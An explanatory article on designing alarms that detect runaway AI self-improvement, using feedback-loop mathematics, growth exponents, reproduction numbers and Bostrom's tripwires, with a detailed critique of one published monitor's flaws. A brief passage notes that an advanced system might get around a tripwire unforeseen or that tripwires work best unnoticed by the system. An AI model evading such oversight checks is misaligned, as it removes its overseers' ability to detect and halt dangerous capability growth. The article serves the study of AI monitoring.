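# Control-Theoretic Alarms for Runaway AI Self-Improvement

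## Self-improvement as a feedback loop, and what an alarm would have to detect

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more to developing its successors. This process might produce a rapid escalation of capability, called an intelligence explosion. Because each improvement can help bring about the next, several researchers describe the process with the mathematics engineers use for feedback loops. Some of them also propose monitoring it as engineers monitor unstable machines, with an alarm that goes off when gains in capability begin to drive further gains.

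I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, the process could repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

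Machines could keep designing better machines without causing an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a capability of 100, the next adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on, the additions never total more than 20. The argument for an explosion therefore needs another premise. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it as a "proportionality thesis", which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The thesis is that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. Whether anything like this holds is an empirical question, and a feedback alarm is an attempt to answer it during development.

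In practice the loop runs through a company, where staff give their current model part of the research. The model writes training software, runs experiments and looks for ways to reach the same performance with less computation. The company uses the results to train a successor. If the successor is better at research, staff give it a larger share of the work, and the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Other loops run alongside this one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists AI that designs better chips, AI that improves chipmaking tools, and AI that rewrites the software around a model without changing the model. Some of these loops take seconds to complete and others take decades.

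News reports often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs its successor with no human help, as in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ord uses the term more broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. The broader definition is more useful for monitoring, because the feedback could become strong well before AI can do the work without people.

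By late 2026 AI was doing most of the programming in this loop, but people still largely directed the work. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the production code at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (iXBT, 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88 percent of changes still needed human input and people remained central to choosing directions and designing experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

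### Feedback, gain and stability

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its own beginning. The feedback is positive if a change comes back around the loop as a further change in the same direction, and negative if it comes back as a change in the opposite direction. A microphone near a loudspeaker can create positive feedback. When someone coughs, the loudspeaker plays the amplified sound, and part of it travels back into the microphone to be amplified again. A technician who turns the amplifier down whenever the room gets louder supplies negative feedback.

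The outcome depends on the loop gain, the strength of the sound after one trip round the loop divided by its strength before. With a gain of 0.5, the cough comes back at half strength, then a quarter, then an eighth. The original and all its returns add up to twice the cough, and the room falls quiet. With a gain of 0.9, they add up to ten times the cough, and the echo takes 22 trips to drop below a tenth of the cough's strength. With a gain of 1.1, every return is louder than the last, and after 50 trips the sound is 117 times as strong as the cough. Ord, who uses the same example, puts the microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker, so a trip takes about a tenth of a second and 50 trips take about five seconds. The howl stops growing only when the equipment reaches its maximum output.

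Engineers call a system stable if a small disturbance dies away and unstable if it grows. For the microphone, the boundary is a gain of 1. A stable system can therefore have strong positive feedback. At a gain of 0.9, feedback multiplies every disturbance tenfold, but the system still settles. The disturbance fades slowly, which is a warning that the gain is close to 1. Sound technicians hear this as ringing in the room shortly before it howls.

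For AI, the cough might be a training trick that makes one model 1 percent more capable. If the gain is 0.5, the extra help from that model adds another 0.5 percent to its successor's capability, then 0.25 percent to the next model's, and so on, for a total of about 2 percent. If the gain is 1.1, each addition is larger than the last, and the total keeps growing without leveling off. Gain is different from the speed of progress, which can be high merely because a company hires more researchers or buys more chips.

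Most useful technologies feed back on their own development a little. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is positive but negligible. The feedback is stronger when an AI model does a large part of the work of AI research, and how much stronger also depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder.

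### Four meanings of "runaway"

Writers use "runaway" for at least four patterns of growth. Each invented series here starts at 100 on a capability index and reaches 150 after a year.

| Pattern | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but steady progress | 50 points more each year | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Self-amplification | half the current level more each year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
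| Super-exponential growth | 50 percent, then 60, 70, 80 and so on | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 734 |
| Finite-time singularity | each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 100 | 150 | 300 | infinite | – |

Fast but steady progress can be dangerous even though capability has no effect on its pace. Ord considers the case in which AI speeds up research tenfold and the curve otherwise keeps its shape, so that a decade of progress happens every year, and counts this among the dangerous outcomes. An alarm that detects only feedback could miss this case, because after the speed-up, further gains in capability no longer increase the pace.

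Self-amplification means that gains in capability cause further gains. In the simplest case, a constant gain above 1 produces exponential growth, in which the index rises by the same percentage every year and by more points each time. But a growth curve alone can't show that capability gains are causing the growth. The series 100, 150, 225 would also appear if AI did no research and a company's output of ideas grew by half each year because its budget did. AI's contribution can be hard to measure even from inside a company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

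Under super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising past any limit. A rising rate does not by itself mean that growth will reach infinity on some finite date, and Ord's paper is largely a warning against reading it that way. If some measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued forever, the measure would outrun every exponential curve and still be finite on every date.

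A finite-time singularity is a date at which the modeled quantity becomes infinite. In the last row of the table, the first doubling takes a year and a half, the next nine months, and the next four and a half months, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physical limits of some kind would make the model fail before that date, but until then it might still describe events better than an exponential curve.

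After one year the four series are identical. After two years they are at 200, 225, 240 and 300, and an index with an error of 10 percent either way could not distinguish 225 from 240. An alarm that went off only once the patterns were obvious would leave little time in the worst case, which is why it helps to have a model of the loop as well as a chart of its output.

### Early models and the first tripwires

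Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, put numbers on the loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff attributed this to the work of computer scientists and reasoned that once artificial researchers equalled the human ones in number, the cost would halve in two years instead. The model has two equations:

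dc/dt = R·x  
d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the combined size of the human and artificial research community, which equals 1 at first; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers; and A is a constant, set so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, so each dollar buys more artificial researchers. For any spending above zero, c becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes about 11 years at Solomonoff's preferred rate of spending, and about 21.5 years at a tenth of that rate. Ord gives a simplified version in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, with the singularity at the end of year four.

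Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The second equation is the weak point because it assumes that each added researcher is as productive as the last. Ord objects that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital to maintain its pace. If progress gets harder fast enough, the same feedback loop does not produce an explosion.

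Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron, called k, corresponds to the loop gain. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and the team inserted rods containing cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before it did. They then drew one rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Before the last step Fermi announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

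At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi made his forecast from knowledge of how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. He could not have made it by extending the earlier readings, which had all levelled off. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve an AI, and says he is not arguing by analogy. He uses the comparison to lay out the possibilities. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds gradually to the growth of the whole economy. If k is far above 1 on short loops, which do not depend on building new chip factories, there is an explosion.

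Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom expected effort to climb steeply after a "crossover", the point beyond which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself, and judged a transition to superintelligence within minutes to years more likely than a slow one. Grace set out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. The step Grace found most open to dispute was the assumption that a high ratio before crossover must lead to explosive growth, or else that crossover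 must be near. The ratio is true by definition, so it can't be used to forecast growth until both of its terms have units.

The field took the word "tripwire" from the same book. Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 13* (2014) describe Bostrom's tripwires as tests that lead to the shutdown of an AI project if the system crosses some boundary, preferably without the system knowing that it is being tested. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies distinguishes tripwires for behaviour, such as an attempt to send radio signals out of a sealed environment, from tripwires for the content of the system's processing and tripwires for ability. Ability tripwires cover new skills, closeness to a capability threshold and, most relevant here, an unusually high rate of improvement. Later policy writing mostly kept the capability threshold. A Carnegie Endowment paper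 (2024), for instance, pairs tripwire capabilities with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such thresholds concern how capable a system is, while a feedback alarm concerns how much that capability is speeding up the next improvement.

### The parts of a monitor

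Fermi's pile had everything that such an alarm needs, and it is a convenient guide to the parts.

1. A loop model describes how today's capability affects the pace of further improvement. Fermi had neutron physics. For AI the model must cover how much of the research AI does and how quickly progress becomes harder.
2. A stability criterion is the value at which the model passes from fading to growth. In the pile it was k = 1. Proposals for AI place it on a growth exponent or on a reproduction number.
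3. A capability measure supplies the readings. Geiger counters clicked and a pen traced the neutron level on paper; an AI monitor reads a capability index that its designers build from test scores or costs.
4. A statistical test decides whether the readings have crossed the criterion or have merely wobbled. Fermi's team could pause after each step and see whether the trace flattened.
5. A response follows the alarm. The team could push the cadmium back in. For AI, Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month and enforced pauses at set levels.

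A fault in any one part is enough to spoil the alarm. A poor index may set it off at random even if the model is right, and a wrong model may keep it from ever going off even if the index is perfect. The pile differs most from AI in the response, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, bricks do not try to push the rod back out. Bostrom worried that an advanced system might get around a tripwire in a way its designers had not foreseen, and that developers might lose patience with a tripwire that kept interrupting their work and undermine it themselves.

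## Alarms based on the growth exponent

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) sets out the most explicit design for a feedback alarm. Its stability criterion uses the growth exponent, p, the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1 percent. An estimate of p clearly above 1 would trigger the alarm, and the operator would respond with power caps, throttles on training jobs or evaluation gates. The paper also offers a certificate of safety to operators whose data pass its tests. The criterion is sound in a restricted form, but the index, one of the theorems and the certificate do not work as printed.

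### Why the boundary lies at 1

At its simplest, the loop model is one equation:

dI/dt = a·I^p

Here, I is the capability index, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. When capability doubles, this speed increases by 41 percent if p is 0.5, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2. Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, a·I^(p−1). As capability rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

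To solve the equation, put everything that contains I on one side, dI/I^p = a·dt, and integrate. For any p other than 1 this gives

I(t) = [I(0)^(1−p) − a(p−1)t]^(−1/(p−1))

If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

The index is 1 divided by a positive power of that bracket, so the index becomes infinite at T. If p is below 1, the bracket grows forever and the index stays finite on every date. If p is 1, the solution is the exponential I(0)·e^(at), which also stays finite on every date. The table shows four cases that start at 1 with a = 0.5 per year.

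| p | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.3 | 41 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 12.2 | 90 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 17.8 | 395 | at 20 years |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 32 | 100,000 | at 10 years |

Growth reaches a singularity only if p is above 1, but growth without a singularity can be more dangerous. With p = 1.01 and the same a, the singularity is 200 years away. With p = 1 and a = 5, there is no singularity, but capability doubles every seven weeks. An alarm based on p alone would eventually go off in the slow case but not in the fast one.

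Real feedback need not follow a fixed power of I. For the general case Jafari and colleagues use the Osgood condition, a classical test of whether a growing quantity can reach infinity in a finite time. Write f(I) for the speed of improvement at level I. Climbing a small step dI then takes a time of dI/f(I), and the whole climb takes the sum of all these small times:

T = ∫ dI/f(I), from I(0) to infinity

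The Osgood condition holds if this sum is infinite, and then no singularity can occur. With p = 1 and a = 0.5, for example, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. If p is 1.2 instead, the first doubling takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many would take only 10 years in total.

Super-exponential growth without a singularity falls between these cases. Ord gives the example f(I) = I·ln I, where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but too slowly for the total time to stay finite. A thousand doublings take about 7 years and a million take about 14. The growth exponent of this system is 1 + 1/ln I, which exceeds 1 whenever I does and equals 1.2 when I is 148. A reading of 1.2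 therefore can't distinguish this system from one with a singularity ahead, and Ord counts a local reading above 1 as only limited evidence of an explosion.

Jafari and colleagues apply these ideas to systems whose exact equation is unknown. Their theorem, which is correct, rules out a singularity if the speed never exceeds a·f(I), where f satisfies the Osgood condition and a stays finite. Such a system can't grow faster than one that never reaches infinity.

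Its counterpart has a fault. Suppose that whenever the index is at or above some level I₁, the speed is at least a·I^p, with a fixed p above 1. A system that starts at I₁ must then reach infinity no later than the equation would. For a system that starts lower, they print this time limit:

T ≤ [I₁^(1−p) − I(0)^(1−p)] / (a(p−1))

The limit is negative whenever I(0) is below I₁. With a = 0.5, p = 1.2, I(0) = 1 and I₁ = 2, it places the singularity at least 1.3 years before the start. The formula gives the time the index would take to climb from 1 to 2 under the equation, but with the sign reversed. Correcting the sign would not be enough, because the theorem's assumptions don't cover levels below I₁, so the index could stall at 1.5. If the index reaches 2, the theorem applies from that date, and the singularity follows within 8.7 years.

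### From benchmark losses to an alarm

The readings come from a fixed set of benchmark tasks. For each task the operator records a loss L, such as the error rate, and a floor, the lowest loss that any system could achieve. The definition reduces to a weighted average, over all tasks, of

ln(L₀/L)

where L₀ is the loss on a chosen reference date. Take a single task with an error rate of 40 percent on that date. The index is 0 on the reference date, 0.69 when the error rate has fallen to 20 percent and 1.39 when it has fallen to 10 percent.

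The operator then calculates the speed by dividing each rise in the index by the time it took, and plots the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of the level. If the speed follows a·I^p, the points lie on a straight line with slope p. A system that gains 1 unit a year at level 2 and 2.3 units a year at level 4 has a slope of ln 2.3 / ln 2, or 1.2. The monitor fits this line to a moving window of readings, so the estimate of p can change as development continues. Jafari and colleagues widen the margin of error to allow for errors that persist from one reading to the next, and split the series wherever its trend breaks.

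The monitor uses a one-sided statistical test to decide whether the slope is high enough. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that p is 1 or less. At the usual 5 percent level, the monitor rejects it only if the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above 1. An estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.15 meets this condition, since 1.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.25 does not, since 1.3 − 0.41 = 0.89.

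Before treating a high slope as a runaway, the operator must check that power, bandwidth and memory are not already limiting progress. The power limit starts from the electricity entering the facility, minus what goes to cooling and conversion losses. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One megawatt of usable power therefore allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ erasures per second. Multiplying by the largest capability gain that one processed bit could bring gives a ceiling on improvement. Data bandwidth and memory bandwidth give two more ceilings in the same way, and the lowest of the three, φ, enters the inequality

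dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

where Φ(I) expresses how well a system at level I turns processing into further capability. A statistically significant slope above 1 with none of these ceilings reached counts as evidence of a runaway. If the slope test does not reject the null hypothesis, the inequality holds and Φ satisfies the Osgood condition, the operator may certify that there is no singularity.

### An index with a maximum and a movable zero

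The index can't become infinite, so the singularity that the theorems describe can't occur in it. If the floor in the one-task example is an error rate of 1 percent, the highest possible reading is ln(40/1), or 3.7. With many tasks, the maximum is the weighted average of such figures, which is finite as long as every loss stays at or above its floor. Jafari and colleagues also define a second kind of singularity, in which the speed becomes infinite at a finite level, but their theorems don't cover it.

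The maximum also distorts the slope. If the error rate halves every year, the index rises by 0.69 a year, the speed is constant, and p is 0. For p to be 1, the index must double at regular intervals, so the error rate would have to fall from 20 percent to 10, then 2.5, then 0.16, which is below the floor. As the losses approach their floors, the index must slow down and the slope must fall, whatever happens to the system's other abilities. In one of Ord's examples, the average time between a system's failures goes to infinity while its score only rises to 100 percent.

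At the other end of the scale, the index is zero on the reference date and negative on any earlier date when losses were higher, so it has no logarithm on those dates. The monitor therefore can't compute its slope at the start of its record, and soon afterwards a tiny error in the index produces a large error in the logarithm.

Jafari and colleagues state that p does not depend on such choices. They claim that it is the same for I and for c·I + b, where c is any positive number and b is any constant, and that benchmark weights and rescaled losses do not affect it either. Multiplying the index by a constant does leave p alone. Adding a constant does not, because the speed stays the same while the percentage change in the level becomes different. The new exponent is

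p × (I + b)/I

Moving the reference date adds such a constant to the index. Suppose one operator uses the date when the error rate was 40 percent, and another uses an earlier date when it was 80 percent. The second operator's index is always higher by 0.69. When the error rate reaches 20 percent, the first operator's index is 0.69 and the second's is 1.39, so the second measures an exponent twice as high. An exponent of 0.6 becomes 1.2, and the choice of reference date alone sets off an alarm.

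Taking logarithms changes the exponent even more. Exponential growth has p = 1, but its logarithm rises at a constant speed, which gives p = 0. In the 10-year case from the table, where p is 1.2, the logarithm of the index has an exponent of 0.2·ln I. That exceeds 1 only after 6.3 years, so a monitor that tracks the logarithm would miss nearly the first two thirds of the run-up. Neither change moves the singularity, because I + b and ln I go to infinity on the same date as I. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that rescaling by a constant and a shift can't create or remove a singularity, but they are wrong that it leaves their measurement of p unchanged.

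### A failed test as a certificate of safety

An operator gets the certificate partly by failing to reject the null hypothesis, but failing to show that p is above 1 does not show that p is 1 or less. In the earlier example, an estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.25 did not trigger the alarm, even though the best guess of 1.3 would mean a singularity in under seven years from a level of 1 with a = 0.5. Worse data make the certificate easier to get, because an operator who tests models rarely, on noisy benchmarks, will have wide margins of error and will almost never reject the null hypothesis.

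Certifying that p is low requires the opposite test, in which the operator assumes that p is 1 or more until the data show otherwise. At the same 5 percent level, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors would have to be below 1. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25 would pass, with an upper edge of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues come close to this rule in one passage, where they require an upper estimate of p of at most 1 "with a one-sided (1−α) band". Elsewhere they certify safety whenever the null hypothesis is not rejected, and their summary of the decision rule requires only that the estimate itself be 1 or less. For most monitors, the data would justify neither an alarm nor a certificate much of the time.

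The other part of the certificate, the check on physical ceilings, can't make up for this, because limited power does not by itself prevent a singularity in the model. If φ is constant at 0.5 and Φ(I) is I^1.2, the inequality permits the same growth as the equation that reached infinity in 10 years, even if power use never rises. The ceiling rules out a singularity only if Φ satisfies the Osgood condition, so the operator has to know how returns to processing change at levels of capability no system has reached.

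Jafari and colleagues propose to learn Φ from the data. The operator divides each measured speed by φ, fits a curve Φ through the results, and then checks that the measured speeds do not exceed Φ times φ. That product is a curve through the middle of the same data, so typically about half the points will lie above it. The capability gain per bit, which they give no way to measure, cancels out of the check. If an operator guesses a value twice as high, φ doubles, the fitted Φ halves and the product stays the same, so the physics has no effect on the result.

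A smaller error could mislead anyone who programs the monitor from the paper. After introducing the inequality, Jafari and colleagues warn that any version dividing Φ by φ is a typographical error. But their final decision rule includes that division, so more power would lower the ceiling on improvement.

### Growth that comes from outside the loop

The framework uses p for two different quantities. In the theory, p describes how the speed of improvement responds to capability when compute, data and energy are held fixed. In the monitor, p is the slope along the company's actual path, where all of those inputs may have grown. Growth driven only by a rising budget can therefore be mistaken for feedback. For example, if the budget doubles every year and an index that starts at 100 rises by 5 points, then 10, then 20, the slope measured between the midpoints of successive years is about 10 and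 then about 5.

Jafari and colleagues do have a formula that separates the sources. It adds the exponent from the AI's own contribution to terms for compute, data and energy, each of which depends on how much that input grows when capability rises by 1 percent. But they estimate these terms from how much each input grows when the company's capital rises by 1 percent. The two are equal only if capital and capability grow at the same percentage rate. If capital rises by 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in capability, the estimate of p includes only half of the contribution from compute and is therefore too low.

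One of their case studies also undermines the idea that p of 1 or less is enough for safety. A company's capital accelerates its own growth so strongly that it becomes infinite on a finite date, and compute grows with it. They conclude that capability stays finite as long as p is 1 or less. But their preceding equation makes the accumulated boost from compute infinite by that date. With p = 1, the logarithm of the index rises by at least the accumulated boost, so the index becomes infinite too. The theorem that rules out singularities doesn't apply because it requires the multiplier a to stay finite.

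Jafari and colleagues do not test any of this on data from real AI systems. The cases they work through are equations with assumed exponents. Their conclusion lists barrier certificates (proofs that a control keeps capability below a set level) among the results, but the paper omits the design of the controls and the robustness proofs "for brevity".

### What remains of the criterion

None of the faults affects the solution of the growth equation, the Osgood condition or the theorem that excludes a singularity under a suitable upper bound, which are all standard mathematics. The threshold of 1 also still applies if the monitor measures a different quantity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold for algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability.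 If a company can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. This measure has a natural zero, which does not move when the reference date changes, and benchmark floors do not impose a maximum on A.

Cunningham and colleagues also hold labor, compute and other outside inputs fixed. To find the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic progress rises when A rises by 1 percent, they add two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries, which may make new ones harder or easier. The second is the effect through the AI, in which better algorithms make a more capable model that then finds more improvements. If the direct effect were 0.3 and the effect through the AI were 0.5, the total would be 0.8, and progress would slow down unless someone added more researchers or chips. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without these additions,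 which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Capability still appears in the second effect, but its scale cancels out. If an analyst squares the capability index, a 1 percent rise in A produces twice the percentage rise in the index, but each 1 percent rise in the index produces half as much research, so the product is the same. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and roughly estimate that feedback becomes self-sustaining if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the recent figure at about 9 percent and think it is rising.

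The measure uses a single value of A, which is accurate only if an algorithmic improvement saves the same share of computing power in every training run. But much of the progress so far has helped large runs more than small ones. If that continues, better algorithms could accumulate faster than a company acquires the computing power to benefit from them.

Even a correct exponent above 1 describes growth only over the measured range. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two students published a curve, fitted to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years, that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve made population roughly inversely proportional to the time left before that date, which corresponds to a p of about 2. According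 to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it predicted the 1970s and 1980s better than many demographers' projections did, but population began to fall behind it around 1993, partly because birth rates had declined. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends such equations, as Ord does, as accurate over a limited interval.

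## Alarms based on a reproduction number

To judge whether an outbreak will grow, epidemiologists can estimate its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, instead of extrapolating the outbreak's curve. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to AI research, where one gain in capability helps to produce others. The paper provides a loop model, a stability criterion and a list of what a monitor would have to measure, but it does not include a statistical test or a response.

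### The quantities in the model

Burtsev measures capability by cost. For a fixed set of tasks, done to a fixed standard at fixed prices, the capability index x is a weighted average of

ln(cost on the reference date / cost now)

If every task becomes half as expensive, x rises by 0.69. A rise of 0.01 means that costs have fallen by about 1 percent. The index climbs at the speed

dx/dt = r·f(x)·e^Φ

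Here r is the basic pace of research, which depends on staff, budget and computing power. The function f(x) describes how productive direct work on improvements is at level x, and e^Φ is the factor by which help from AI multiplies the pace. Four quantities determine how f and Φ behave:

- Recursive gain, a, is the potential effect of capability on research. If a is 1, a rise of 0.01 in x makes research 1 percent more productive, provided that the company can use all of the extra help.
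- Operational closure, χ, is the share of this potential that reaches the next model. It lies between 0 and 1. Some of the potential goes to waste if, for example, staff can't review the AI's ideas quickly enough or lack the computing power to test them.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is the rate at which progress becomes more difficult. If σ is 0.5, a rise of 0.01 in x makes direct work on improvements 0.5 percent less productive.
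- The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in capability and the extra research help that results from it.

Closure is different from autonomy. A company whose staff efficiently check and adopt AI-generated ideas can have high closure, while a fully automated research system has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation.

Burtsev multiplies a by χ to get the realized gain, g, and divides by the hardening to get the reproduction number:

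R = χa/σ = g/σ

Suppose a is 1, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.5. A rise of 0.01 in x then makes research 0.6 percent more productive through the AI and 0.5 percent less productive through harder problems, so R is 1.2. (The paper's conclusion misprints the formula, and its introduction prints "R > 1" for the stable case as well as the unstable one.)

### Why the boundary lies at R = 1

Imagine two companies on the same path until one of them finds a trick that puts it slightly ahead. Let ξ be its lead and v the speed of the company behind. The lead slows the leader down by the fraction σ·ξ(t), because it now faces harder problems. It also speeds the leader up by the fraction g·ξ(t−τ), because the leader had a better AI a short time ago and the help from that AI is now arriving. The lead therefore changes at the rate

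dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vg·ξ(t−τ)

Without feedback, g is 0 and the trailing company catches up. The lead fades at the rate vσ, so it lasts 1/(vσ) years on average. With feedback, the lead also generates new lead at vg times its own size per year. Over its lifetime it generates vg/(vσ) = g/σ times its own size, and this ratio is R. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, explains the epidemic version in the same way. Someone who infects β people a day and stays infectious for 1/γ days infects β/γ people in all.

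The speed v cancels out because faster research makes a lead more productive but also uses it up sooner. In this model, a company that multiplies its budget can make progress several times as fast without moving closer to the boundary.

To check that the delay does not move the boundary either, try a lead that grows or shrinks as e^(λt). Substituting it into the equation gives

λ + vσ = vg·e^(−λτ)

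The left side rises with λ and the right side falls. At λ = 0 they equal vσ and vg. If g is larger than σ, the right side is larger there, so the two sides meet at a positive λ and the lead grows. If g is smaller, they meet at a negative λ and the lead shrinks toward zero. The delay τ doesn't affect whether the lead grows or shrinks, because e^(−λτ) is 1 at λ = 0. This is a general property of positive systems, in which a lead never turns into a deficit. Briat (2017), in *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays*, lists as a known result that such a system with a constant delay is stable exactly when the same system without the delay is stable.

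### The link to the growth exponent

R = 1 and p = 1 are the same boundary in the simplest version of the model. If there is no delay and g and σ are constant, the speed is

dx/dt = r·e^((g−σ)x)

Let A = e^x, the factor by which costs have fallen since the reference date. Its speed is A times dx/dt, so

dA/dt = r·A^(1+g−σ)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + g − σ, which exceeds 1 exactly when g exceeds σ, and so when R exceeds 1. This agrees with the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration, where the direct effect of past discoveries corresponds to 1 − σ and their effect through the AI corresponds to g. The earlier figures of 0.3 and 0.5 for these effects give a σ of 0.7 and an R of 0.71.

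R is a good guide to whether a loop amplifies but a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Away from the boundary, a high R can go with very weak acceleration when σ is small, because p − 1 = σ(R − 1). If g is 0.02 and σ is 0.01, R is 2 but p is only 1.01. If g is 2.4 and σ is 2, R is 1.2 but p is 1.4.

R does avoid one fault in the monitor of Jafari and colleagues, whose slope changes with the reference date. A new reference date adds a constant to x, which affects neither g nor σ. Rescaling x divides both by the same number, so R doesn't change. But R does depend on using a logarithm. If σ = 2, g = 1.5 and r = 1 per year, then R = 0.75 and p = 0.5, and two companies that start with A at 1 and 1.21 reach 36 and 37.21 after ten years. The lead shrinks from 21 percent to 3 percent but grows from 0.21 to 1.21 in absolute terms. The reproduction number is 1.5 when calculated from A instead of x.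 Burtsev's boundary concerns proportional leads, and someone who cares about absolute ones would need a different boundary.

The delay also means that an exponent above 1 no longer implies a finite-time singularity. If help always arrives half a year late, the help available over the next half-year comes from models that already exist, so capability stays finite during that time. The same is true of each half-year after that. Ord shows that a singularity requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero.

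### Invisible crossings and stable sprints

The equation for λ gives the speed at which a lead grows once R is above 1. With R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the answer depends on vσ:

| vσ (per year) | Lifetime of a lead without feedback | Time for a lead to double with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 37 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.7 years |
| very large | close to zero | 1.9 years |

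The last row gives the limit on how fast the lead can grow, however much research effort is added. When vσ is very large, λ is negligible beside it, so the equation reduces to e^(λτ) = R, or λ = (ln R)/τ. Only a shorter delay would make the lead grow faster. Epidemiologists use the same relation when every infection takes equally long to pass on, as in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. Without the delay, λ is vσ(R − 1), which matches Brouwer's growth rate for the simplest epidemic model, γ(R − 1).

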